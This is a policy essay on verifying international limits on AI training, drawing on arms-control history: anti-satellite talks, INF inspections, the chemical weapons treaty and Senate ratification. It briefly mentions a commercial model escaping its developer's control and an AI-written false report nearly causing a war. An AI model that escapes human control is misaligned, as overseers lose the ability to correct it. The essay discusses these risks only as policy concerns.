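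The United States and the Soviet Union had already reached one agreement about space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring satellite inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. Satellites then had only a few uses, and each kind looked and moved differently.

That changed in the 1970s. Spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. American officials worried that a Soviet space station would provide cover for work on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet officials feared that the Space Shuttle could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Armies and navies had also begun to depend on satellites for navigation, intelligence and targeting, and companies were starting to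 sell satellite services.

President Carter set out in 1978 to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that it was a civilian craft, but they could not find a good way to prove it would never attack a satellite.

The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals in the early 1980s. Its March 1984 report to Congress, which Vaynman and Volpe quote, contained both parts of their argument. Some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites, which "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a complete ban. Inspections could help, but the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk" to American military and civilian activity in space. In the last round, American officials again stressed the need for inspections and again refused to accept the disclosure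 that inspections would involve.

Other historians blame the collapse of détente, the easing of Cold War tension that ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled before the invasion, and that Carter and Brezhnev still signed SALT II in June 1979. This is a good answer for the first round of talks but a weaker one for the second. Reagan had announced a large missile-defense program in 1983, much of it to be based in space, so his administration had its own reasons for telling Congress that a ban was unworkable.

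The United States and the Soviet Union did not reach a treaty on anti-satellite weapons, but no unlimited race followed. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* counts these weapons among the cases where the two countries held back without a formal agreement, each expecting the other to respond in kind.

### Where does AI fit?

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from outside, with any sign of their purpose found only in the code. They also expect AI to spread through both the armed forces and the economy, so that even limited access to one system could reveal information about many others. They conclude that these two problems will obstruct international controls on military AI even if the rivals are equal and both want an agreement.

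Their data support that forecast less directly than it appears. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Yet they describe AI as this kind of technology. AI also covers several things, which do not all belong in the same category.

Trained models fit the dead zone best. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written while Hickey worked at OpenAI, argues that a model becomes harder to classify as it becomes more general. A model that answers customers' questions can also summarize intercepted messages, and one that plans deliveries for a retailer can plan them for an army. Extra training for a military task takes far less data than the original training. Hickey wrote that armed forces still made little use of such models. If Lonergan is right that a false report written by AI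 had nearly started a war by the spring of 2026, at least some military staffs now rely on them.

Data centers are a harder case. Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology because they are large and need a lot of power, but a single site may handle commercial, scientific and secret government work. Hickey rates computing power as easier to classify than data and algorithms, the other two main inputs to a model, but he thinks it would still be difficult to tell civilian from military use.

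Inspectors might not need to tell commercial models from military ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the wars could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have had to distinguish a farmer's truck from an army's, but the loss to the economy would have been enormous. A compute cap is similar because it applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose. It would avoid the problem that defeated the anti-satellite talks, but it would also restrict business. A declaration agreement also covers every large run but forbids none, so it avoids that problem without restricting business.

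A rule for all large runs would therefore move data centers out of the dead zone and closer to warships and combat aircraft, which states have managed to limit. But limits on data centers would be harder to verify. States checked limits on warships with their own intelligence, and they kept other inspections narrow. Under the Korean Armistice of 1953, for instance, inspectors could count weapons only at certain ports of entry. Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data center are doing, so inspectors would need much closer access than they ever had to shipyards.

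Governments could reduce that problem by keeping secret work in separate buildings. Inspectors at a commercial site would then see fewer military secrets, but the separate buildings would be an obvious place to hide a banned run. Governments could limit that risk by exempting only small sites from inspection. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations took 90 days and 45 megawatts. At a site limited to 10 megawatts, the same run would take more than a year. Better training methods would weaken this safeguard, as they weaken any threshold, and the exemption would not help an armed force that wanted to do secret work on a large scale.

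Some military applications are easier to distinguish from civilian ones than others. Hickey considers weapons and other hardware much easier to classify than models, because a missile or a ship is built for a few tasks and costs a lot to convert. Software that helps officers plan a campaign lacks these features. But some hardware is also hard to classify. Vaynman and Volpe place recent drones in the dead zone, since many military drones look the same as commercial ones.

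| What an agreement limits | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | How much could inspections expose? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of general models | No | A great deal | Cyber weapons |
| Only military training at large data centers | No | A great deal | Anti-satellite weapons |
| All large training runs | They do not need to | A great deal | Warships, but with closer inspection |
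| AI in nuclear command systems | No | The most sensitive military secrets | None |
| Large crewless ships and aircraft | Usually | Little, if the limit is on size or number | Warships and combat aircraft |

### When better monitoring makes an agreement harder

Daley's essay looks at how the trade-off would change over time. His example is a declaration agreement in which a technical body run jointly by the United States and China receives records of chip use and can ask for access when something looks wrong. Chinese analysts might use those records to work out how quickly the United States could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its shortages were, and which sites did national security work.

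AI makes such inferences easier. An analyst could combine a series of bare compliance reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to reconstruct the timetable of a laboratory's experiments. Because the records can be stored, a government that hands over harmless-looking data today also has to consider what a much better system could extract from them in five years. In a Belfer Center seminar announcement, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman raised the same concern about small satellites and other new sensors, which can help verify an agreement but also increase what it exposes.

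Daley expects a loop. A government that fears leaks would limit the data it provides, which would leave the other side unsure whether that government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the legislature, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies would cite that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would require more access, which would revive the fear of leaks. Better analysis would not break the loop, because it improves spying as well as verification.

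People who demand stricter checks may be sincere. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists found that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that all of these would favor the cheater, while supporters assumed they would work against him.

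Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A filterable system would separate the facts inspectors need, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold, from everything else, and would let the inspected country check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore the rest would not be enough. Cryptography can already do something like this for narrow questions. For example, a chip could in principle prove that it had performed no more than a certain number of operations without revealing them.

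Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks. Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. He adds that no filter can control what a country's own spies learn by other means. He proposes joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed, and a trusted panel that would examine claimed ways of cheating and publish its conclusions but not instructions for cheating. An international group of seismologists spent two decades on similar groundwork for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

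The loop is plausible, but Daley gives no case in which it ran its full course. It also leaves out an opposing pressure. A government that demands more access must usually grant the same access itself, which can make it ask for less, as the United States did during the INF negotiations.

### "Anytime, anywhere"

The United States had asked the Soviet Union for on-site inspections for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, write that the United States almost always made the demands on verification and the Soviet Union often resisted. The missiles were small and moved on trucks, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere," meaning almost free access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet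 Union refused, calling such inspections a way to study its weapons.

American officials came to share that worry about their own sites. Soviet inspectors with the same rights could have visited American factories and learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended doing without inspections, and American policy makers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

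Coe and Vaynman's account does not show that the United States began to retreat from intrusive inspections because the Soviet Union called its bluff and accepted them. American officials began to consider narrower inspections in 1986, and in October of that year, at the Reykjavik summit, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive verification in principle. The United States still presented a comprehensive inspection plan in March 1987, and by July the Soviet side had agreed to parts of it. The two governments were therefore changing their positions over the same period. The prospect of Soviet inspectors probably made American officials take the danger more seriously.

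Soviet leaders changed their minds for a different reason. They came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the armed forces but not weaken the country.

The resulting treaty gave inspectors a lot of access, but only to listed sites. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history completed in 1993 (Harahan, 2019), Americans could inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Soviet inspectors could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. The two sides could conduct more than 340 inspections in the first year. Escorts accompanied every team. The new American agency that ran the inspections had a deputy director for counterintelligence selected by the head of the FBI.

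The hardest problem was the missile factory at Votkinsk. The Moscow Times (2012) explains that it had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that was permitted. An SS-20 might therefore have left the factory inside an SS-25. American engineers found a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing how the SS-25 worked. The sensor was a filter in the sense that Daley proposed decades later.

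An AI agreement would need something comparable, which would be harder to build. At Votkinsk, inspectors could answer the question with a single measurement of a solid object. To confirm the size of a training run, they might have to repeat part of it with the company's own code and data. American officials who want free access to Chinese data centers would therefore have good reason to ask early whether they would allow Chinese inspectors into a site that also serves the Pentagon.

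### Limits on particular military uses

If general models are hard to inspect, governments could limit some of the weapons that use them. Hickey prefers this approach because it would preserve AI's economic benefits. Lamberth and Scharre likewise wrote in 2023 that a ban on all military AI is unachievable but that limits on some uses might work.

They see little promise in inspecting a weapon's software, because a government could install a banned program as soon as the inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like a violation. They would rather limit things that outsiders can see. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because nobody could easily check what a missile carried. An AI agreement could similarly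 limit all armed drones below a certain size, however intelligent they were. This would probably work better for large crewless ships and aircraft, since such drones closely resemble commercial ones.

Governments could also agree on how machines should behave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for crewless ships that meet other vessels, based on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous maneuvers near each other. Each navy could program its ships as it liked, and the other would judge only what the ships did. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend rules on behavior for technologies in the dead zone. They accept that the other side could respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

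Rules on behavior can collapse quickly in a war. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers lost their way and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. AI systems make mistakes too, and an enemy might not believe that an attack was a mistake. Some of the most important rules would also be impossible to verify. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that a person would approve any decision to launch a major operation, but neither Washington nor Beijing could see whether the other had complied.

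Narrow limits would not stop a commercial model from escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a pathogen. But they could make an accidental war less likely, and preventing one is where each government most clearly needs the other's restraint. A limit on crewless warships would not open commercial data centers to inspectors. It would also last longer than a compute threshold, because better training methods do not make ships harder to see.

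## Would AI companies support an agreement as chemical makers once did?

Any agreement on large training runs would bring inspectors into buildings that American companies own. Chemical makers faced similar inspections in the 1990s and lobbied for the treaty that required them. Drug makers faced the prospect of inspections a few years later and objected. Neither industry depended on weapons for its income, so that alone cannot explain why the chemical makers supported the treaty.

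### How chemical makers came to want a treaty

The chemical industry had once opposed arms control. In the 1960s it lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 agreement not to use poison gas in war, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. Its reputation then suffered badly. Veterans sued Dow, Monsanto and five other companies that had made Agent Orange, a defoliant that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 American suppliers were refusing to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

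Companies with that history had a lot to gain from publicly helping to ban chemical weapons, and they had little to lose because they sold pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that in September 1989, representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a global ban. The companies also had a commercial reason to want every country to join. ICCA, the industry's international council, argues that controls distort competition unless they apply everywhere. American companies already worked under strict export controls, and a treaty would put some of the same burden on their foreign rivals.

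The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, worked with the government on the Chemical Weapons Convention for close to 20 years and helped write its rules for inspections and record-keeping. It then tested those rules in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to White House campaign material on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Industry, business support CWC*.

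The resulting treaty required very little of most companies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing nine days before the Senate vote, includes Senator Joseph Biden's summary of who would have to report.

| Chemicals | Who has to report | American sites or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and their direct ingredients, with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 |
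| Direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above one ton | Fewer than 35 |
| Indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Companies that make, import or export more than 30 tons | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers of more than 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 |

Companies in the last row only had to fill out a short form giving a plant's location and general range of production. Inspectors could visit no more than 20 such plants in the country each year, so a given plant had about a 1% chance of a visit. Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics and explosives did not have to report at all.

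### Protecting trade secrets

The CMA had not always believed that inspections were safe. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, one of the industry's leaders on the treaty, said that manufacturers had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential." Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, read this out at the hearing. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, replied that Carpenter had said this during the negotiations and now thought the protections were adequate.

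The main protection during routine visits was a facility agreement. A company would tell the Commerce Department which areas and processes it wanted to hide, and the department would help write rules for that plant that kept inspectors away from them. Another government could accuse a company of breaking the treaty and ask for a challenge inspection. American officials would then negotiate what the inspectors could see, and the company could refuse to let them in without a search warrant. Inspectors who leaked secrets could be personally liable.

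Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a smaller company in Houston, still worried that a competitor could copy a process just from seeing the order of the equipment or the temperatures. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory cited a government trial at a rocket-propellant plant. Inspectors there used samples taken outside the building to work out the ingredients and much of the production process, all of which was classified.

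Her example shows that limiting access to a building may not keep what happens inside it secret. But it came from a mock challenge inspection at a military plant, and the CMA's companies expected mostly routine visits. No government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, concluded that some risk to trade secrets was unavoidable but that companies could reduce it by preparing in advance. Chemical makers had prepared in this way and accepted the remaining risk.

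### What was the trade threat worth?

The convention also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring its members to stop trading certain weapons ingredients with them. American negotiators under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush had insisted on this penalty to put pressure on hostile states. By 1997 it put American companies at risk too, because the Senate had not yet approved the treaty.

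In 1996 the CMA said that staying out of the treaty could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in exports. Under Helms's questioning, Webber corrected this to $500–600 million in imports and exports combined. Helms also said that one pesticide, Amiton, accounted for more than half of the figure and went mostly to countries outside the treaty, where sales would continue. Webber did not have the numbers to answer him.

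Even $600 million was only 0.16% of the industry's $365 billion in annual sales. The threat gave lobbyists a good argument in 1997, but it is too small to explain two decades of work on the treaty. Companies also wanted to repair their image and wanted foreign competitors to follow similar rules. The low burden on most companies mattered at least as much.

Opponents thought the large companies wanted an advantage over smaller competitors. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, then a former defense secretary, as saying that big companies get along well with big government and that their skill at dealing with regulators acts as a barrier to smaller ones. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that up to 8,000 companies might have to report, four times the government's estimate. Webber answered that a third of the CMA's members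 had sales below $100 million. A better answer is that the reporting thresholds spared most small companies any serious burden.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* accused the CMA of supporting the treaty because it hoped to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The CMA pointed out that American export controls would stay in force. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26, after adding conditions.

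### Why drug makers objected to the bioweapons protocol

The drug industry did not oppose inspections on principle. The White House material listed its trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), among the supporters of the chemical weapons treaty. But in July 1998, PhRMA warned that inspections under a new biological weapons protocol could expose proprietary information, damage companies' reputations and make medicines more expensive (quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*).

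By 2000, PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade group, had accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating. It still objected to routine visits, and it wanted each investigation to require approval by a three-quarters vote. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 governments on the executive council vote against it. With PhRMA's rule, 11 governments on a council of that size could block an investigation by withholding their votes.

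Experience had made the drug industry wary. In 1994 the State Department arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana and handled the visit badly. Bailey told the senators about another risk of such visits. After touring an American drug plant, Russian visitors announced at the front door that it was making biological weapons. They spoke in Russian, and the American press did not pick it up. A chemical company could answer a similar charge by showing that it had none of the listed ingredients, but a drug company would find the charge harder to answer because many of the microbes and tanks it ordinarily uses could also be used in a weapons program.

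When the United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley mentioned business secrets, but most of his statement was about whether the protocol would work (State Department, International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*, 2001). He said that chemical weapons ingredients can be made only in a small number of recognizable plants, so a government can list them all, and any unlisted plant is suspicious. In biology, he said, thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, and they change often. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced accurate or complete information.

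Mahley also wanted to protect biodefense, the government's research into defending against germ weapons. The United States had the largest such program of any country in the talks, and so had the most to expose. The Institute for Policy Studies' *A costly US mistake on germ weapons* suggested that Washington was avoiding embarrassment, since its chief negotiator had told Congress that some agencies' biological work could "raise ambiguities" about its purpose. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials said both projects were defensive, which inspectors might have found hard to confirm.

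The drug industry alone is therefore a poor explanation for the rejection. In the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that the industry's lobbying had decided the matter. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but his account fits the record. American negotiators had raised the same concerns since 1995, and the Defense Department and the CIA had their own secrets to protect. The industry influenced the decision less directly. Its demands for limits on access helped weaken the proposed inspections, and officials could then say that the inspections would not catch anyone.

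Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American announcement. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to delete the protections for business secrets and end separate export controls once the protocol took effect. American officials could face the same demand to end export controls if they negotiated a compute cap with China.

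### Is AI more like chemicals or biology?

Whether AI companies would support an agreement depends on how large a training run has to be before the agreement covers it. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs tens of thousands of chips, and only a few American companies carry out runs of that size. Like the companies in the top rows of Biden's table, they are few, easy to identify, and large enough to employ people who deal with inspectors. A much lower limit, such as the 16 chips in the MIRI draft, would cover universities, hospitals and start-ups, creating the long and constantly changing list of sites that Mahley described. As training methods improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips each year, which pushes an agreement towards a lower limit.

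AI differs from both industries because a compute cap would limit what AI companies sell, whereas the chemical treaty banned substances that chemical makers hardly sold. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the organization that enforces the chemical treaty as a model for an AI inspectorate, especially for the way it involves industry. But they note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still mostly work, while AI changes enough within 6 to 24 months to make procedures outdated.

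A declaration agreement would require AI companies to accept terms closer to those chemical makers accepted: paperwork, inspections and some exposure of secrets, but no loss of products. Under a compute cap or a halt, the companies would give up much more than the chemical industry did.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier." Its central request, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signers feared that AI systems doing AI research could advance faster than people could understand or control them, and they wanted governments to be able to buy time. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*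 stresses that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list of signatories, which has 1,134 names. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior people signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

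The list shows that many of the people who build the models want a way to slow down, but it is weaker evidence of what their employers would accept. An engineer's signature does not commit a company to let anyone into its data center, and the AI statement does not specify what the tools would be or who would decide to use them. The CMA's letter to the Senate in April 1997, by contrast, carried the names of dozens of presidents, chief executives and other senior managers, including Dow's chief executive and an executive vice president of Monsanto. It endorsed a finished treaty whose burdens they had already tested.

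Some invented numbers illustrate their argument for an international effort. Suppose two American laboratories can each race or slow down, and an accident at either would cost each of them 50. If both race, each earns 10 and the chance of an accident is 10%, so each expects 10 − 5 = 5. If both slow down, each earns 8 and the chance falls to 2%, so each expects 7. If only one slows down, the other takes its customers and earns 14, the slower one earns 2, and the chance of an accident is 8%.

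| | The other laboratory races | The other laboratory slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **This laboratory races** | 5 | 10 |
| **This laboratory slows down** | −2 | 7 |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each AI company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer to slow down together. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of discussing the "need" to slow down.

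A binding national rule would solve the problem if the two American laboratories were the only ones. But if a Chinese laboratory kept racing, took enough customers to cut each American laboratory's earnings to 3, and kept the chance of an accident at 8%, each American laboratory would expect a payoff of −1 under the national rule. Both would then oppose that rule but support an international one. A laboratory can therefore sincerely reject national limits while asking for international ones.

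The same position also suits a laboratory that wants no limits, because endorsing a treaty requires no sacrifice as long as nobody expects one. The CMA's support was easier to believe because its members spent money and staff time on trial inspections before they knew whether the Senate would approve the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Rules at home

The companies' record on domestic rules is mixed. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta also opposed it, partly because of how it would affect open-weight models. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

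OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules, which is consistent with its position in 2024. One national law is easier for a company to follow than fifty state laws, and a weak one that overrides them could leave companies with fewer obligations. In September 2026, leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord, but it does not bind Chinese companies, and because it is voluntary, a company can back out if safety becomes expensive.

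Campaign money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favor strict state regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Both groups have mainly fought over American law, so a senator who voted for a treaty could not assume that either group would support the treaty.

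Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further than most. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. In his September essay, he called for slower development but also for tighter export controls on China, which dismissed the proposal. An AI company may have to choose between supporting an agreement and supporting export controls, whereas the chemical industry could support both because its treaty did not require the United States to relax its controls.

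### Laboratories, chip makers, cloud providers and open-weight developers

The companies in the AI industry sell different things, so they would lose different things under an agreement.

Frontier laboratories would worry most about revealing their methods. The dates and sizes of their training runs are valuable to competitors, and the code and data that inspectors might need to confirm a run's size are much more valuable. Facility agreements could protect some of this. For example, a laboratory could let inspectors count its chips but require them to use equipment in its own building when they repeat parts of a training run. Laboratories already tell investors and cloud providers a good deal about their computing plans, so a declaration to the US government would not be a large step, but letting China see it would be.

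Chip makers have fought hardest over trade. Nvidia has opposed export controls and proposals to build location tracking into its chips. A chip inventory would need serial numbers and perhaps tracking, which could make foreign customers suspicious. But Nvidia might welcome a bargain in which China accepted limits and the United States relaxed its export controls. Its audited accounts show $17 billion in sales to China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025. That was 13% of its revenue, about 80 times the share that the CMA said chemical makers had at stake. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and sells no chips, would see such a bargain as a concession to its rivals.

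Cloud providers own many of the buildings that inspectors would visit, and they process other companies' data there. A chemical maker could decide for itself how much of a plant to show, but Amazon or Microsoft would also need the consent of its customers, some of which are government agencies. Still, these companies will support restrictions that help them. In 2025 both backed a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia opposed it. Congress left the measure out of that year's defense bill.

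Developers of open-weight models depend on being free to publish them. A declaration agreement with a high threshold would hardly affect these developers, but an agreement to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands might forbid them to release their best models. In July 2026, supporters of open weights published a letter that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic responded that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (Willison, 2026).

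The table gives the likely position of each group, inferred from what the companies sell because nobody has yet shown them the text of an agreement.

| Company | Declaration agreement | Compute cap | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | Could support it if inspectors cannot see their methods | Divided between leaders and followers | Mostly opposed |
| Chip makers | Wary of tracking, unless sales to China grow | Opposed if it reduces total demand for chips | Opposed |
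| Cloud providers | Could support it if customers' data stays private | Divided, since many also build or fund models | Opposed |
| Open-weight developers | Little affected by a high threshold | Could gain by catching up with the leaders | Opposed |

The table omits incident notices because they would not limit any AI company's products. Companies would mostly worry about publicity and lawsuits, and the government could address that concern by keeping the reports confidential.

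### Would leading companies support limits that protect them?

Rumsfeld's argument about large chemical companies is at least as strong for AI. Suppose that monitoring a data center and preparing reports costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $100 million. A large AI company might accept heavy paperwork partly because newcomers could not afford it.

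The suspicion does not apply equally to every agreement. A compute cap would hurt the companies with the most chips, because they could no longer train larger models than their competitors. Any company that could afford a training run at the cap could match their scale, and the lead would then depend on who had better methods. A halt would let the company with the best model keep selling it while no competitor was allowed to overtake it. But that company would also lose its next model, which is often what its investors are paying for.

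A limit can be a good idea even if companies support it out of this kind of self-interest. The chemical treaty banned chemical weapons even though it also helped large companies. The danger is that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. High thresholds, like those in the chemical treaty, would exempt small companies, and governments could pay part of the remaining costs.

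Outsiders can't easily judge how much the companies have at stake. Nvidia, as a listed company, must publish audited accounts, but the figures that usually circulate for OpenAI and Anthropic are unaudited annualized rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. Those figures also describe current sales, while a cap or a halt would mainly affect future ones. Senators should treat any estimate of what an agreement would cost these companies at least as skeptically as Helms treated the CMA's.

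### What could replace the trade threat?

In the chemical case, other countries could hurt American companies by joining a treaty the United States had stayed out of. It is hard to see who could do that in AI. Taiwan makes most of the leading chips and the Netherlands makes machines needed to produce them, but both rely on the United States for their security and would be very reluctant to cut off its companies. The European Union could refuse to admit models from countries outside an agreement. American companies would take that seriously because Europe is a large market, though Washington would probably retaliate.

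Access to the Chinese market might work as a reward for supporting an agreement. It would appeal much more to Nvidia than to the AI laboratories, though perhaps less than it once did, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are already allowed to buy. Congress would also have to accept a reward that strengthened China.

The threat of stricter rules at home would probably do more to win companies' support. If companies expected Congress or the states to impose tough limits after a serious accident, they would have a reason to help write an international agreement that also bound their Chinese competitors. The incidents of 2026 have embarrassed several laboratories, but nothing has yet damaged the industry the way Bhopal and Agent Orange damaged chemical makers.

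The United States could also write a trade penalty into an AI agreement, as it did with chemicals. Members would refuse to sell chips or cloud computing to countries that stayed out. American negotiators would intend the penalty for other countries, but if the Senate hesitated, it would fall on American companies, giving them a reason to lobby for approval.

Companies could find out whether they can tolerate inspections before there is a treaty. A laboratory and a cloud provider could invite friendly inspectors to check the size of one finished training run, then see what else the inspectors learned. Drug and biotechnology experts did something similar, but only after the United States had rejected the protocol. They worked with CSIS, a Washington think tank, on ways to monitor industry sites while protecting proprietary information.

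## What would the Senate ask for, and could it be paid?

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could block one even if every AI company supported it. A president can seldom find enough senators who already like the text. Presidents have usually won the remaining votes with weapons programs, money or conditions that the Senate writes into its resolution of approval.

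### What earlier presidents paid

In 1963 Kennedy's party held about two-thirds of the Senate, but many southern Democrats were wary of a test ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said they could accept the Limited Test Ban Treaty if the government tested aggressively underground, kept its weapons laboratories modern, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improved its ability to detect Soviet tests. Kennedy promised all four safeguards, and wrote to the Senate's leaders that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward." The Senate approved the treaty 80–19.

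The first safeguard largely kept the treaty from slowing the arms race. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,030 nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty still achieved its other purpose, ending most radioactive fallout, which was what much of the public wanted.

Nixon had an easier time with SALT I. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88–2, but Senator Henry Jackson objected that the executive agreement on offensive missiles allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 launchers and the United States 1,710. The Senate voted 56–35 for his amendment requesting that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union, and then approved the agreement 88–2. The amendment left SALT I unchanged but committed later negotiators to equal ceilings. Defense Secretary Laird also told Congress that his support depended on money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

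Bill Clinton won the Senate's approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly by accepting conditions. The Senate attached 28 of them in 1997 and approved the treaty 74–26. One barred samples taken at American sites from leaving the country for analysis. Clinton also agreed to merge the independent arms control agency into the State Department, as Helms wanted, and promised in writing to withdraw if the treaty came to endanger American security in certain ways. Congress went further in the 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention gives no government.

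To win Senate approval of New START, Barack Obama mainly offered money. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republicans' lead negotiator, wanted more spending on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The administration raised its ten-year plan to about $85 billion, including a new uranium plant in Tennessee. The Senate approved the treaty 71–26 in December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favor, including both Tennessee senators. Kyl voted no. Budget cuts soon reduced the funding, and Republicans complained that Obama had broken his promise.

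| Agreement | President | Senate vote | Main payments | What the payments did to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy | 80–19 | Underground testing, laboratories, readiness to resume | Testing continued underground |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Nixon | 88–2 | New submarine and bomber, equality in the next treaty | New weapons within or outside the limits |
| SALT II | Carter | No vote | MX missile, higher defense spending | Carter made the payments and shelved the treaty |
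| Chemical Weapons Convention | Clinton | 74–26 | 28 conditions, agency merger, withdrawal promise | Weakened inspections in the United States |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton | 48–51 | Program to maintain warheads without testing | The Senate rejected the treaty |
| New START | Obama | 71–26 | About $85 billion for the warhead complex | Little, since the treaty did not limit factories |

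### The treaty that no payment saved

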